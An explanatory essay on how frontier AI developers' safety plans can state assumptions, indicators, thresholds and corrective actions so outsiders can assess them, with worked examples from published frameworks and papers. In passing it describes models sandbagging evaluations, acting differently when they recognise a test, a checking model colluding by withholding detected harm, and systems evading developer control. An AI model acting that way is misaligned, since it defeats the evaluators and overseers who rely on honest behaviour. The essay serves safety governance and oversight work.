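# What an AI Safety Plan Must State to Be Assessable: Assumptions, Detection of Violations and Corrective Action

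## What makes a safety plan possible to assess

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later adjustments. A safety plan is any document in which such a developer explains how it will keep the risk from its AI systems acceptable. Twelve companies had published a standing policy of this kind by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

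Most of these plans deal with severe harm. California's legislators set the threshold at a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Part of the danger is misuse, such as someone with little training using a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The rest is misalignment, where systems act against the instructions of the people who run them, by evading their control or sabotaging their work. Many plans also cover the automation of AI research, because it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, while only some companies evaluate their models for deception.

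Misalignment is the harder of the two to plan for. If a model can provide dangerous information about pathogens, a competent tester can usually find this out by asking. But a system that might act against its developers may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as a reason why the company cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own criteria for such systems.

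### The documents in which plans appear

A safety framework is a company's standing policy that ties tests of dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, nine months after critics publicly challenged AI companies to write down their plans. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do so that the developer can judge whether it could cause serious harm. They depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, because weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe.

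OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a simple example of linking tests to safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. These rules date from April 2025, and the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026.

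A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, whereas a framework applies to every model a company will build. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that the argument must be defensible. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers to meet a broader duty to be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or release.

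A risk report is a company's periodic statement of how much risk its current models pose and why it believes so. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report is meant to cover the risk that remains after safeguards, whether the benefits justify that risk, and any notable cases where the company departed from the practices it described in its last report.

An assessor will usually need all of these documents, because the parts of a plan tend to be spread across them. The framework contains the thresholds and promised actions, and the risk report contains the current evidence. The company's assumptions are often hardest to find. METR's list of nine elements common to published frameworks includes capability thresholds, the timing of tests and the conditions for halting development, but it has no entry for assumptions, which are covered only to the extent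 that the descriptions of threats imply them.

### Goal, intention, commitment, plan

A document can be called a safety plan whatever kinds of statements it contains. The table gives four invented examples of such statements, all about the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What would show a failure |
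|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Nobody outside the company will ever obtain our model weights." | A theft, if it comes to light |
| Intention | "We intend to strengthen the protection of our weights as our models become more capable." | Nothing in particular, since it has no date and no amount |
| Commitment | "We will not train a model above our cyber threshold until an outside firm has spent 30 days trying to steal its weights and has failed." | Training such a model without the test |
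| Plan | "We assume that a thief would move more than 50 gigabytes out of our computing cluster in a day. The security team checks outgoing traffic every hour. Above that figure the duty engineer disconnects the cluster within 30 minutes, and the head of security reconnects it only after finding the cause." | A theft below 50 gigabytes a day, a late disconnection, or a reconnection with the cause still unknown |

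A goal describes a desired state of the world. An intention gives a direction, which the speaker can abandon without breaking a promise. A commitment binds the speaker to do something or refrain from it, often on a condition. A plan specifies who will do what and when, and gives a reason to expect those actions to work. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tests a plan by asking "who does what, when, how and why?" BlueDot is discussing plans for the whole field, but the question applies equally well to a single company's plan.

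Real documents mix these kinds, sometimes openly. Anthropic keeps a roadmap of safety work alongside its framework and describes the items as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". If it misses a goal, Anthropic has only to report the miss. Such goals can still be concrete enough to check. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded two of them as achieved, the launch of a set of ambitious research projects and an internal report on data retention, and replaced the first with more detailed goals.

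The same policy also contains a conditional commitment. If Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and an outsider would struggle to check what Anthropic believes. GovAI argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. That seems right, since readers of an honest goal at least know what the company has not promised, but they also have less to hold the company to.

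### How the parts of a plan depend on each other

An earth dam illustrates the remaining terms. Water always seeps through such a dam, so the conclusion that it is safe depends on the assumption that the seepage is too slow to carry soil away. This is a critical assumption, a statement that, if false, makes the conclusion about safety fail. A violation is an event or state in which a critical assumption is false or a measured value has passed a stated limit. In the dam, a violation begins when the seepage starts to carry soil away.

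Nobody can look inside the dam, so the operator watches an indicator, something measurable that shows whether the assumption still holds. Here the indicator is the flow from a drain at the foot of the dam. The threshold is the indicator value, fixed in advance, at which someone must act, such as 50 litres a minute (all figures in this example are invented). The corrective action is what the plan requires after a violation, including who does it, how soon, and what condition must be met before it ends. In this example, the duty engineer opens the outlet gates the same day, lowers the reservoir by five metres and keeps it there until the flow has stayed below 20 litres a minute for two weeks.

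Whether this saves the dam depends on two intervals. Detection delay is the time from a violation to its discovery by someone able to act. Response time runs from the discovery to the moment the corrective action takes effect. Suppose that moving soil pushes the flow past 50 litres at once, that the dam collapses ten days later, and that the reservoir needs four days to fall. If an inspector reads the drain once a week, the detection delay can reach seven days. Seven and four make eleven, and the dam collapses with its gates open. With a daily reading the worst case is five days. The general condition is:

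detection delay + response time < time from violation to serious harm

Each part of the weekly plan looks sensible by itself. Someone can find the fault only by adding up the times, so all of them must be written down.

The parts also depend on each other in less obvious ways. The operator measures the drain rather than the height of the water because of the assumption about soil. The threshold depends on the action because the engineer needs enough warning to complete it. If the outlet gates are small and the reservoir needs twelve days to fall, even continuous measurement gives warning too late, and the engineer has to choose a lower threshold that is reached before any soil moves. Relying on the indicator also means assuming that the water leaves through the drain and not somewhere else.

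The comparison with dams understates the difficulty for AI developers in two respects. Dam engineers can estimate from past collapses how long erosion takes, but nobody has a comparable record for severe harm from AI. Some AI harms also leave no time to act. A thief who has copied a model's weights can keep them permanently, so a plan against theft has to set its thresholds well short of the violation.

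### The meaning of "assessable"

An outsider can assess a safety plan if they can name an observation that would show the plan failing and can check whether the promised action followed. Both are necessary, because if a company announces a precise threshold but responds in private, an outsider will know that action was due but not whether the company took it.

Published promises vary widely by this measure. Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months can be checked from the dates of the reports. OpenAI's rule for its High level is harder to check because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider can see that OpenAI has released a model and which level it assigned, but the phrase itself sets no limit on the remaining risk, although OpenAI described the 2025 version as having stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize"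 means in practice.

Outsiders can only partly assess whether Anthropic has reached its threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, or for Anthropic to expect them to, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times. But part of the comparison is with the rate Anthropic would have expected without automation, and deciding what caused a doubling takes judgement. Outsiders could dispute a claim that the company was still below the threshold, but they could hardly settle the dispute from public information.

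The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, found that companies lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk. Their risk thresholds are often implicit in the responses they choose, rather than tied to measurable evidence of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as being at an early stage, which limits how good any indicator can be at present.

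A plan can be assessable without being good. The invented plan in the table is easy to assess but has an obvious flaw. A thief could send out 40 gigabytes a day and have a 2,000-gigabyte model in fifty days, with no alarm and no breach of procedure. A reader can find this flaw because the company wrote down its assumption.

The opposite case is a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it. Its plan may be sound, and it may have a good reason for silence, since describing defences helps attackers. Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for redaction, together with legal duties, trade secrets and privacy. It calls a risk report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. When such a report covers models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must give a nearly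 complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who then comments publicly. A plan may therefore be assessable by some readers and not others, so any claim that a plan is assessable should specify by whom.

Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in great detail, in advance, which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument at each threshold instead of a fixed list of measures, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a much weaker reason not to say, once a test exists, what result would count as failure. Unless developers state this, outsiders cannot tell whether a plan is sound or has just been lucky so far.

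Four kinds of evidence help show whether real plans contain these parts and whether the parts work. The record of other industries shows what happened where regulators required a written argument for safety, though engineers understand the hazards of a dam or a railway far better than anyone understands those of a frontier model. Reviews and scores of published plans show what developers have written, but a company could score well while ignoring its own plan. Outsiders with access to company evidence can compare the plan with what the company does, although they see only what the company chose to show them. The incidents of 2026 are the most direct test of detection delay and response time under real conditions, but they are few and exclude any violation that nobody has yet discovered.

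## Stating the assumptions a plan depends on

Developers base many safety decisions on capability evaluations. When a model fails dangerous tasks in testing, its developer usually concludes that it cannot cause severe harm. Test results alone do not support that conclusion, because a dangerous model would produce the same results as a harmless one if the testers chose the wrong tasks or never got the model's best work. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers should have to state and defend every assumption that leads from their test results to a claim of safety.

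### From a test result to a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart break the evaluation of an existing model into four steps. Evaluators first work out how the model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, stand-ins for the harmful activity, such as breaking into a practice network instead of a real power company's. Next they try to get the model to complete these tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for example by withholding it or pausing its training until the developer has dealt with the risk.

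If the model fails the proxy task, the developer treats it as safe to deploy, which depends on three assumptions. The first, adequate elicitation, is that the model failed because it lacks the ability, not because the evaluators tested it badly. The second, proxy validity, is that any system able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, so a model that can't do the proxy can't do the dangerous task. The third, complete threat modelling, is that the evaluators tested for every danger the model could pose.

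A company also has to decide whether to train its next model, which nobody can test yet. Evaluators therefore choose precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, design proxy tasks for them and run those tasks on current models. For example, Barnett and Thiergart expect that a model will manage basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. If a precursor appears, the company stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions. This adds several assumptions, including that the precursor will appear early enough for a test to catch it.

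| Assumption | Can developers justify it for misuse by people? | Can they justify it for systems acting autonomously? |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly, though well-resourced attackers make it hard | Much harder |
| Proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks | Possibly, with expert knowledge of the field | Unclear how |
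| Evaluators bring out the model's abilities adequately | Possibly, if evaluators have more access than attackers | Unclear how |
| **Future models** | | |
| Evaluators have considered every route open to the next models | Not yet, perhaps later | No |
| Proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| The dangerous abilities cannot arise without the precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
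| Evaluators bring out the precursors adequately | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Enough computing power separates precursor from danger | Not at present | Not at present |
| Evaluators track everything that increases capability | Perhaps, with honest reporting by developers | Perhaps, with honest reporting by developers |
| Forecasts from the evaluations are accurate | No track record yet | No track record yet |

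Misuse is easier to assess than harm by an autonomous system because evaluators need to find only the routes that a human attacker could find, and to get only as much from the model as an attacker could. They can also gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training and by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose), while the public has only monitored access. Evaluators have no comparable human standard for an autonomous system, which might find a route to harm that none of them thought of, or do the dangerous task in a way a human wouldn't, without using the skill the proxy measures. It might also underperform in tests on purpose.

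The assumption that a precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one is especially difficult to defend, because no method exists for predicting the size of the gap or even whether there will be one. Both abilities could arise together from some third factor. Forecasters could earn trust through a track record, but few generations of models may remain before a dangerous one, which would leave few chances to build that record.

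The number of assumptions matters as well as their quality, since the conclusion needs all of them. If seven independent assumptions each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven held would be 0.95^7, or about 70%. To reach 95% overall, each would need a chance of about 99.3%. Real assumptions overlap, so they are more likely to hold together than independent ones, but the conclusion can never be more likely than the least likely assumption it needs.

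### The proposal to halt

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators who rely on evaluations to make developers publish their assumptions and justifications, leaving out anything that would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review both. Regulators could forbid further development, and some deployments, if a developer failed to list its assumptions or justify them adequately. They could do the same if an evaluation showed a sufficiently high probability that a system is dangerous, or that future systems will become dangerous before adequate security exists. Barnett and Thiergart say development of high-risk systems should stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

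Combined with the verdicts in the table, this comes close to a call to stop now. A developer of a high-risk system whose safety case depended on forecasting future models from evaluations would fail the review, because Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. The developer could rely on safeguards instead, but those also depend on assumptions. When evidence is missing, Barnett and Thiergart put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas someone who thinks a halt would be very damaging will want evidence of danger first. The case for declaring assumptions holds either way, because even a regulator who would never order a halt needs to know what a company's safety claims depend on.

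### What has changed since 2024

The assumption that tests elicit a model's full capabilities has become harder to defend for autonomous systems. Barnett and Thiergart cited early research showing that models can underperform strategically. By 2026 Anthropic itself accepted that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so it can hardly treat a failed test as proof that the model lacks the capability.

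Misuse testing has a different weakness. It assumes adequate elicitation, and that assumption can become false after release even if the evaluators did everything right. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that someone outside the company may discover a better elicitation method that needs only ordinary access. Users of a released model would then suddenly have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

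Threat modelling and proxy tasks have advanced less. Most company frameworks cover the same few dangers, but that agreement does not show that the list is complete. Shah and colleagues say that attempts to misuse a model can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but concede that more research is needed on how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

The evidence on forecasting is more encouraging, at least for averages. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who found that average scores on broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. They also cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. But performance on single tasks is often much less predictable, and a dangerous ability may show up on only a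 few.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

Barnett and Thiergart worked out what a known procedure assumes. A company examining its own plan needs a more general method, and RAND, an American policy research institute, developed one for the US Army. The Army had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extrapolating trends, which works badly when no single future is very likely. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from the assumptions in an existing plan and ask which could fail.

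In assumption-based planning, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important, or "load-bearing" in Dewar's later term, if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. It is vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen within the planning period would make it false. A plan may contain hundreds of assumptions, but only those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need close attention.

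Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which develops the method, illustrates this with a dinner for two. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing, because without the guest there is no dinner. It is vulnerable on a first date but fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. An assumption the host never noticed making, such as that the guest likes seafood, is more dangerous. Once the host notices it, they can check it by asking the guest.

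Planners can look for hidden assumptions by supposing that each action in the plan has failed and asking what would explain the failure. Suppose an AI company plans to use a second model to check the first model's outputs and report anything harmful. The plan would fail if the checking model missed the harm, or if it detected the harm but withheld that finding. A planner who considered only the checking model's accuracy would overlook the second possibility. Shah and colleagues identify it as collusion between models, and say that any safety argument based on supervision must hold up against it.

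Plans can also create assumptions. In another of Dewar's examples, a firm facing a cheaper rival decides to rebuild its factories in a novel way. This stretches its finances, so the firm now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, even though interest rates had nothing to do with the original threat. Other assumptions are explicit at first but become implicit as the plan succeeds and becomes routine. The organisation forgets why the plan worked and stops checking whether those reasons still apply.

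The method then produces three things for each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns the assumption is failing. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Repairing an unreliable car before the dinner is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. They were writing for an army, but the condition applies equally to a model that may recognise when someone is testing it.

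Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a Fatal Oversight* gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case where planners did not state the assumptions their plan depended on. The approved plan relied on Iraq's existing police and army to keep order after Saddam Hussein fell. An earlier commander, General Anthony Zinni, had assumed that the government would collapse and therefore called for 380,000 American troops. The government did collapse, and the planners had not discussed a fallback. The two plans differed in size because of this one assumption, and a reviewer who saw only the troop numbers could not have told which was sounder.

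There is little evidence that the method prevents failures. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers one or two hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, and recalls a manufacturer that in late 2000 was planning as though the economic boom would continue. These are the developer's own anecdotes, however, and Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. Dewar also warns in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) that the method, which tests existing plans, is not useful for planning from scratch.

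### DeepMind's assumptions as a worked case

The DeepMind paper suits this kind of test because it states its assumptions and argues for each at length. To prevent severe harm from misuse and misalignment, Shah and colleagues would keep dangerous abilities away from malicious users, try to train models that pursue the intended goals, and use monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if that training fails. They call the work a research agenda with many open problems, and Google (2025) presented it as a starting point for discussion, so it would be unfair to expect a finished plan. Still, the approach depends on five stated assumptions, and a reader can ask what would show each one to be false.

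| Assumption | An observation that would refute it | Does the paper name one? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep building frontier AI by scaling up learning and search with more computing power, data and better algorithms | Progress slows to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, or another approach takes over | Yes, both, but with no measure of either |
| AI capabilities will not stop at the level of the best humans | Scores level off at expert level across many tasks despite large increases in computing power | No |
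| The arrival date of highly capable AI is uncertain and could fall before 2030 | Strong evidence that such AI is decades away | No |
| Automated research could set off accelerating progress | Returns to research too low to sustain the acceleration | No, though it discusses the quantity to measure |
| Capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort put in | Many abilities go from absent to reliable in one step, with no matching rise in inputs | In part, through three limits without numbers |

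The second, third and fourth assumptions are reasons for caution. If AI stops at human level, arrives late or never speeds up research, DeepMind will have prepared for a danger that did not come. It will also have given something up, because the paper favours measures that fit current methods over slower research that might give stronger guarantees. But the safety measures would not have failed, so these assumptions are not critical, and their missing refutations matter less than they appear to in the table.

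Acceleration is the one for which a refutation would be easiest to supply. Shah and colleagues use a growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort that goes into improving it, and θ is a constant:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then effort is I = cA, and the equation becomes dA/dt = θc^λ × A^(1+λ−β). The growth rate rises over time when λ is larger than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. The best data come from computer chess, where r is about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to rule out 1. The median estimate in other fields is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. A precise measurement well below 1 for AI research would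 count strongly against acceleration from software alone, although a growing stock of computers could still produce it. Shah and colleagues identify the right quantity but do not say what value would change their minds.

The failure of the first assumption is a serious problem only if a new approach replaces the current one. Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans would then no longer be appropriate and that they would have to reconsider fundamentally. If the current approach instead stops making progress, much of DeepMind's research becomes irrelevant, but the danger also recedes. Shah and colleagues therefore state what would falsify the assumption and what would follow, but not how large a share of frontier models would have to use a new approach before they reconsidered.

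The plan depends most on its fifth assumption, approximate continuity. This assumption justifies preparing only for abilities that researchers can foresee and leaving the rest for later, because it implies that warning signs will come first. Sudden improvements are tolerable if they are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, each stays within a narrow skill, and none takes a model from incapable to reliable at a task in one step.

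The evidence is fairly good but limited. Most reported jumps on individual tasks are below 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues searched for cases where a model went from chance to above 90% and found only a few. The two they describe, a set of mathematical word problems and a task designed to trip up language models, both involved increases in computing power of about tenfold or more. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies keep the surrounding software fixed while the model grows, which may hide larger jumps.

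A more serious difficulty is that the continuity assumption relates progress to inputs such as research effort, not to time. If automated researchers multiplied research effort a hundredfold in a month, a huge advance in that month would be consistent with the assumption, but people would still need days or weeks to notice a danger and respond to it. Continuity alone therefore cannot guarantee that they would detect the danger and respond before it caused serious harm. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also speed up safety research, and they expect it to help safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates for the foreseeable future. The plan thus also depends on safety research keeping pace, which is not among its five stated assumptions. Shah and colleagues say that DeepMind may need to invest more in automating safety research if it falls behind, but they don't say how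 anyone would measure whether it has.

*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a review of the paper, strongly endorses three of the other assumptions but calls continuity "scary as all hell". That alarm seems justified if a company uses the assumption to argue that a particular model is safe. The standard can be lower when the assumption is used to decide which research to do first, because a mistake there misdirects some work but leaves time to change course.

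Shah and colleagues state two more assumptions outside their list of five. One is that dangerous abilities will arise in models from centralised development. They say this would fail if a dangerous ability came from combining several components that are each easy to reproduce. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them.

The other assumption is that models remain poor at learning new concepts while in use. A model that could learn powerfully in use might change its goals after training, and the paper sets this risk aside for now. Its evidence includes ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is already dated, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. A high score does not show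 that a model's goals will change, and Shah and colleagues had other reasons for their view. They also wrote that it was important to keep monitoring this learning ability. But they gave no score at which DeepMind should stop deferring the risk, so a reader cannot tell whether the plan should change because of this result.

### Assumptions about people and institutions

All five of DeepMind's listed assumptions are about technology. Plans also depend on whether particular people will be able to do what the plan requires of them, and this assumption often goes unstated. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how outsiders can identify such assumptions. It examines five American proposals for governing AI, which came from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, a group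 of 24 scholars, the California legislature and four US senators.

For each proposal, they wrote down why to govern, what to govern, who would do it and how. They then identified what had to be true for those answers to fit together. For example, a proposal that gives auditors a role assumes that capable auditors exist, and one that requires licences in order to prevent catastrophes assumes that licensing would prevent them. They found that all five proposals relied on standards for managing risk and on information passing between developers, users and government. There was much less agreement about which technical measures work. Only the California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely.

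Four of the five assumed that independent auditors have the capacity and access to examine AI systems. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on this, because some auditors lack independence and audit standards are often poorly defined. The same doubt applies to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, which needs experts who can judge whether a developer has justified its assumptions. If there are too few such experts, the review would either delay every developer or become a formality.

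A CSET report by Narayanan and colleagues divides assumptions into factual ones about the state of the world, capacity ones about skills and resources, mechanism ones about whether a technique works, and normative ones about what should happen. An assessor can use these four kinds as a checklist for a company's safety plan. For example, a plan to disconnect a compromised system within 30 minutes assumes that someone with the authority to do it is awake, which is a capacity assumption. The report examines only five documents, which cannot represent whole sectors, and a proposal that doesn't mention an assumption does not necessarily reject it. The report also leaves out the question of when to act, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures.

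### Writing an assumption that someone could refute

A usable assumption has four parts besides the assertion itself. The scope says which models, uses and period it covers. The justification gives the evidence, and the confidence says how probable the company thinks the assumption is. The refuting observation is a result that would make the company give the assumption up. "AI capabilities will not jump suddenly" has none of these. Here is a rewritten version with invented limits, using the evidence in the DeepMind paper:

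| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Dangerous abilities will not go from absent to reliable between one of our models and the next. |
| Scope | Models we train before the end of 2028, each with at most four times the computing power of the one before. We test 40 fixed tasks in hacking, biology and AI research, using the best elicitation known at the time. |
| Justification | Researchers have found few jumps from chance to above 90%, and the two clearest came with increases in computing power of about tenfold or more. |
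| Confidence | 90% that neither refuting observation occurs in the period. |
| Refuting observation | Three or more tasks go from below 10% success to above 90% between consecutive models, or the average score comes out more than 20 points above the forecast we recorded before training. |

The two refuting observations put numbers on DeepMind's three limits. A jump is too large if the score on a task rises from 10% to 90%, and such jumps are too frequent if they occur on three tasks. The average score detects a leap that is too general, even when no single task counts as a jump, such as when twenty tasks rise from 10% to 80%. The scope excludes a model with ten times the computing power of its predecessor, because the known jumps happened at about that scale, so a company that wanted to train one would have to make a new argument.

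A plan that gives a confidence figure for an assumption should also state the period the figure covers. A company that was 90% confident that an assumption would hold for each model separately would be only about 59% confident that it would hold for five in a row, if the chances were independent. The plan should also give the basis for the figure. Shah and colleagues propose stress tests in which a red team, whose job is to attack the plan, tries to show that one of its assumptions is false. If a capable red team tries and fails, that is better support for the assumption than the opinion of the people who wrote the plan, particularly if the two groups work separately and so do not share blind spots.

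Readers can now criticise the entry in detail, whereas they could only object that the original sentence was optimistic. They might say that 20 points is too generous, since Owen's margin of error applied to a tenfold increase in computing power and this entry allows only a fourfold one. They might also ask who chose the 40 tasks. How often to run the tests and what to do if the assumption fails are separate decisions, but neither can be made until someone has written down what would count as failure.

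### Whether a list can ever be complete

A list of assumptions may give false comfort by looking complete, since no planner can think of everything. The method's supporters accept that planners will miss some. Dewar writes that planners cannot identify every way a plan could fail, and that his dinner could still be ruined by a mudslide, a kitchen strike or a meteorite. Barnett and Thiergart describe their ten assumptions as non-exhaustive.

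Dewar replies that an incomplete list lets other people find the gaps. He recommends presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites a newcomer to add something that seems obvious to them. In his experience, this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions. The aim is to reduce avoidable surprises, and the most avoidable ones come from assumptions the planners chose to make.

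This defence of lists is convincing when the aim is to improve a plan, but weaker when a company uses its list to argue that a model is safe. Complete threat modelling is one of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions, and for autonomous systems it means that the model will not find a route to harm that every human reviewer has missed. Adding reviewers makes this assumption more likely to be true but cannot establish it. Publication also has limits, because some entries would help attackers. If those entries are withheld, only reviewers with confidential access could fill the gaps.

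A developer can deal with the risk that its list of assumptions is incomplete in two ways. It can add protection that works even against dangers it did not foresee. DeepMind's second line of defence is meant to do this by treating the model as an untrusted insider and restricting what it can reach. The developer can also include the assumption that the list is complete, and state how confident it is in that assumption and what observation would refute it. If outside reviewers find one new critical assumption in their first month and none in the next six, the developer has some reason to think that few obvious ones remain. If they are still finding one every month, it should not base a claim of safety on the list.

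## Detecting that an assumption has failed

To detect that a critical assumption has failed, a company needs to choose an indicator and a threshold for it, measure often enough to catch the failure early, and know how often the measurement will be wrong. Suppose a company assumes that dangerous abilities will not jump from one model to the next, and names the test scores that would refute this. If it runs the tests only once a year, the assumption could be false for most of that year before anyone notices.

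### Working back from an acceptable risk

A developer can derive its thresholds from the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, using methods from aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead cap the probability of a specific harmful event, for example at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

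Ideally, a regulator would set the risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. According to Campos and colleagues, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance in early 2025.

The developer then builds a risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. Experts might judge which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The score on those tasks becomes a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the danger. A key control indicator is a stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the monthly number of jailbreaks (inputs that get past them).

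Risk and control indicators have paired thresholds. If the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires the third level on a published scale of security against theft. These thresholds are meant to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

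Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk without safeguards, and the chance that attackers get past the safeguards determine the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tolerance is a 1% chance of the harm per year, and the risk model gives a 20% yearly chance if attackers could use the AI model freely. The safeguards must then limit the attackers' chance of gaining free use to 5%, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. If a more capable model raised the 20% to 50%, the safeguards would have to limit that chance to 2%. If the best available safeguards could only reduce it to 10%, the developer would have to keep the risk without safeguards at or below 10%, which limits how capable the model may become. Campos and colleagues expect this last situation to be common because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

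A developer that uses this method has to watch both indicators, since a new jailbreak can invalidate the safety argument even if the model hasn't changed. Campos and colleagues call for tests throughout training and after release. They would test whenever computing power grows by a set amount and also at regular intervals, because better prompts and tools can make a model more capable without further training. They would also watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

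The link between a test score and a probability of harm is the least reliable part of the method. Campos and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish with current techniques. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method fails when the danger is an AI system escaping its developer's control. There is no accepted list of steps leading to that outcome and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave are still immature.

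### Watching the assumptions directly

Estimates of probability can be badly wrong, even in mature industries. Boeing assumed that a certain battery failure on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this case to argue for a method that does not need such estimates. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) adapts RAND's assumption-based planning to engineering. Her method requires someone to monitor every assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime.

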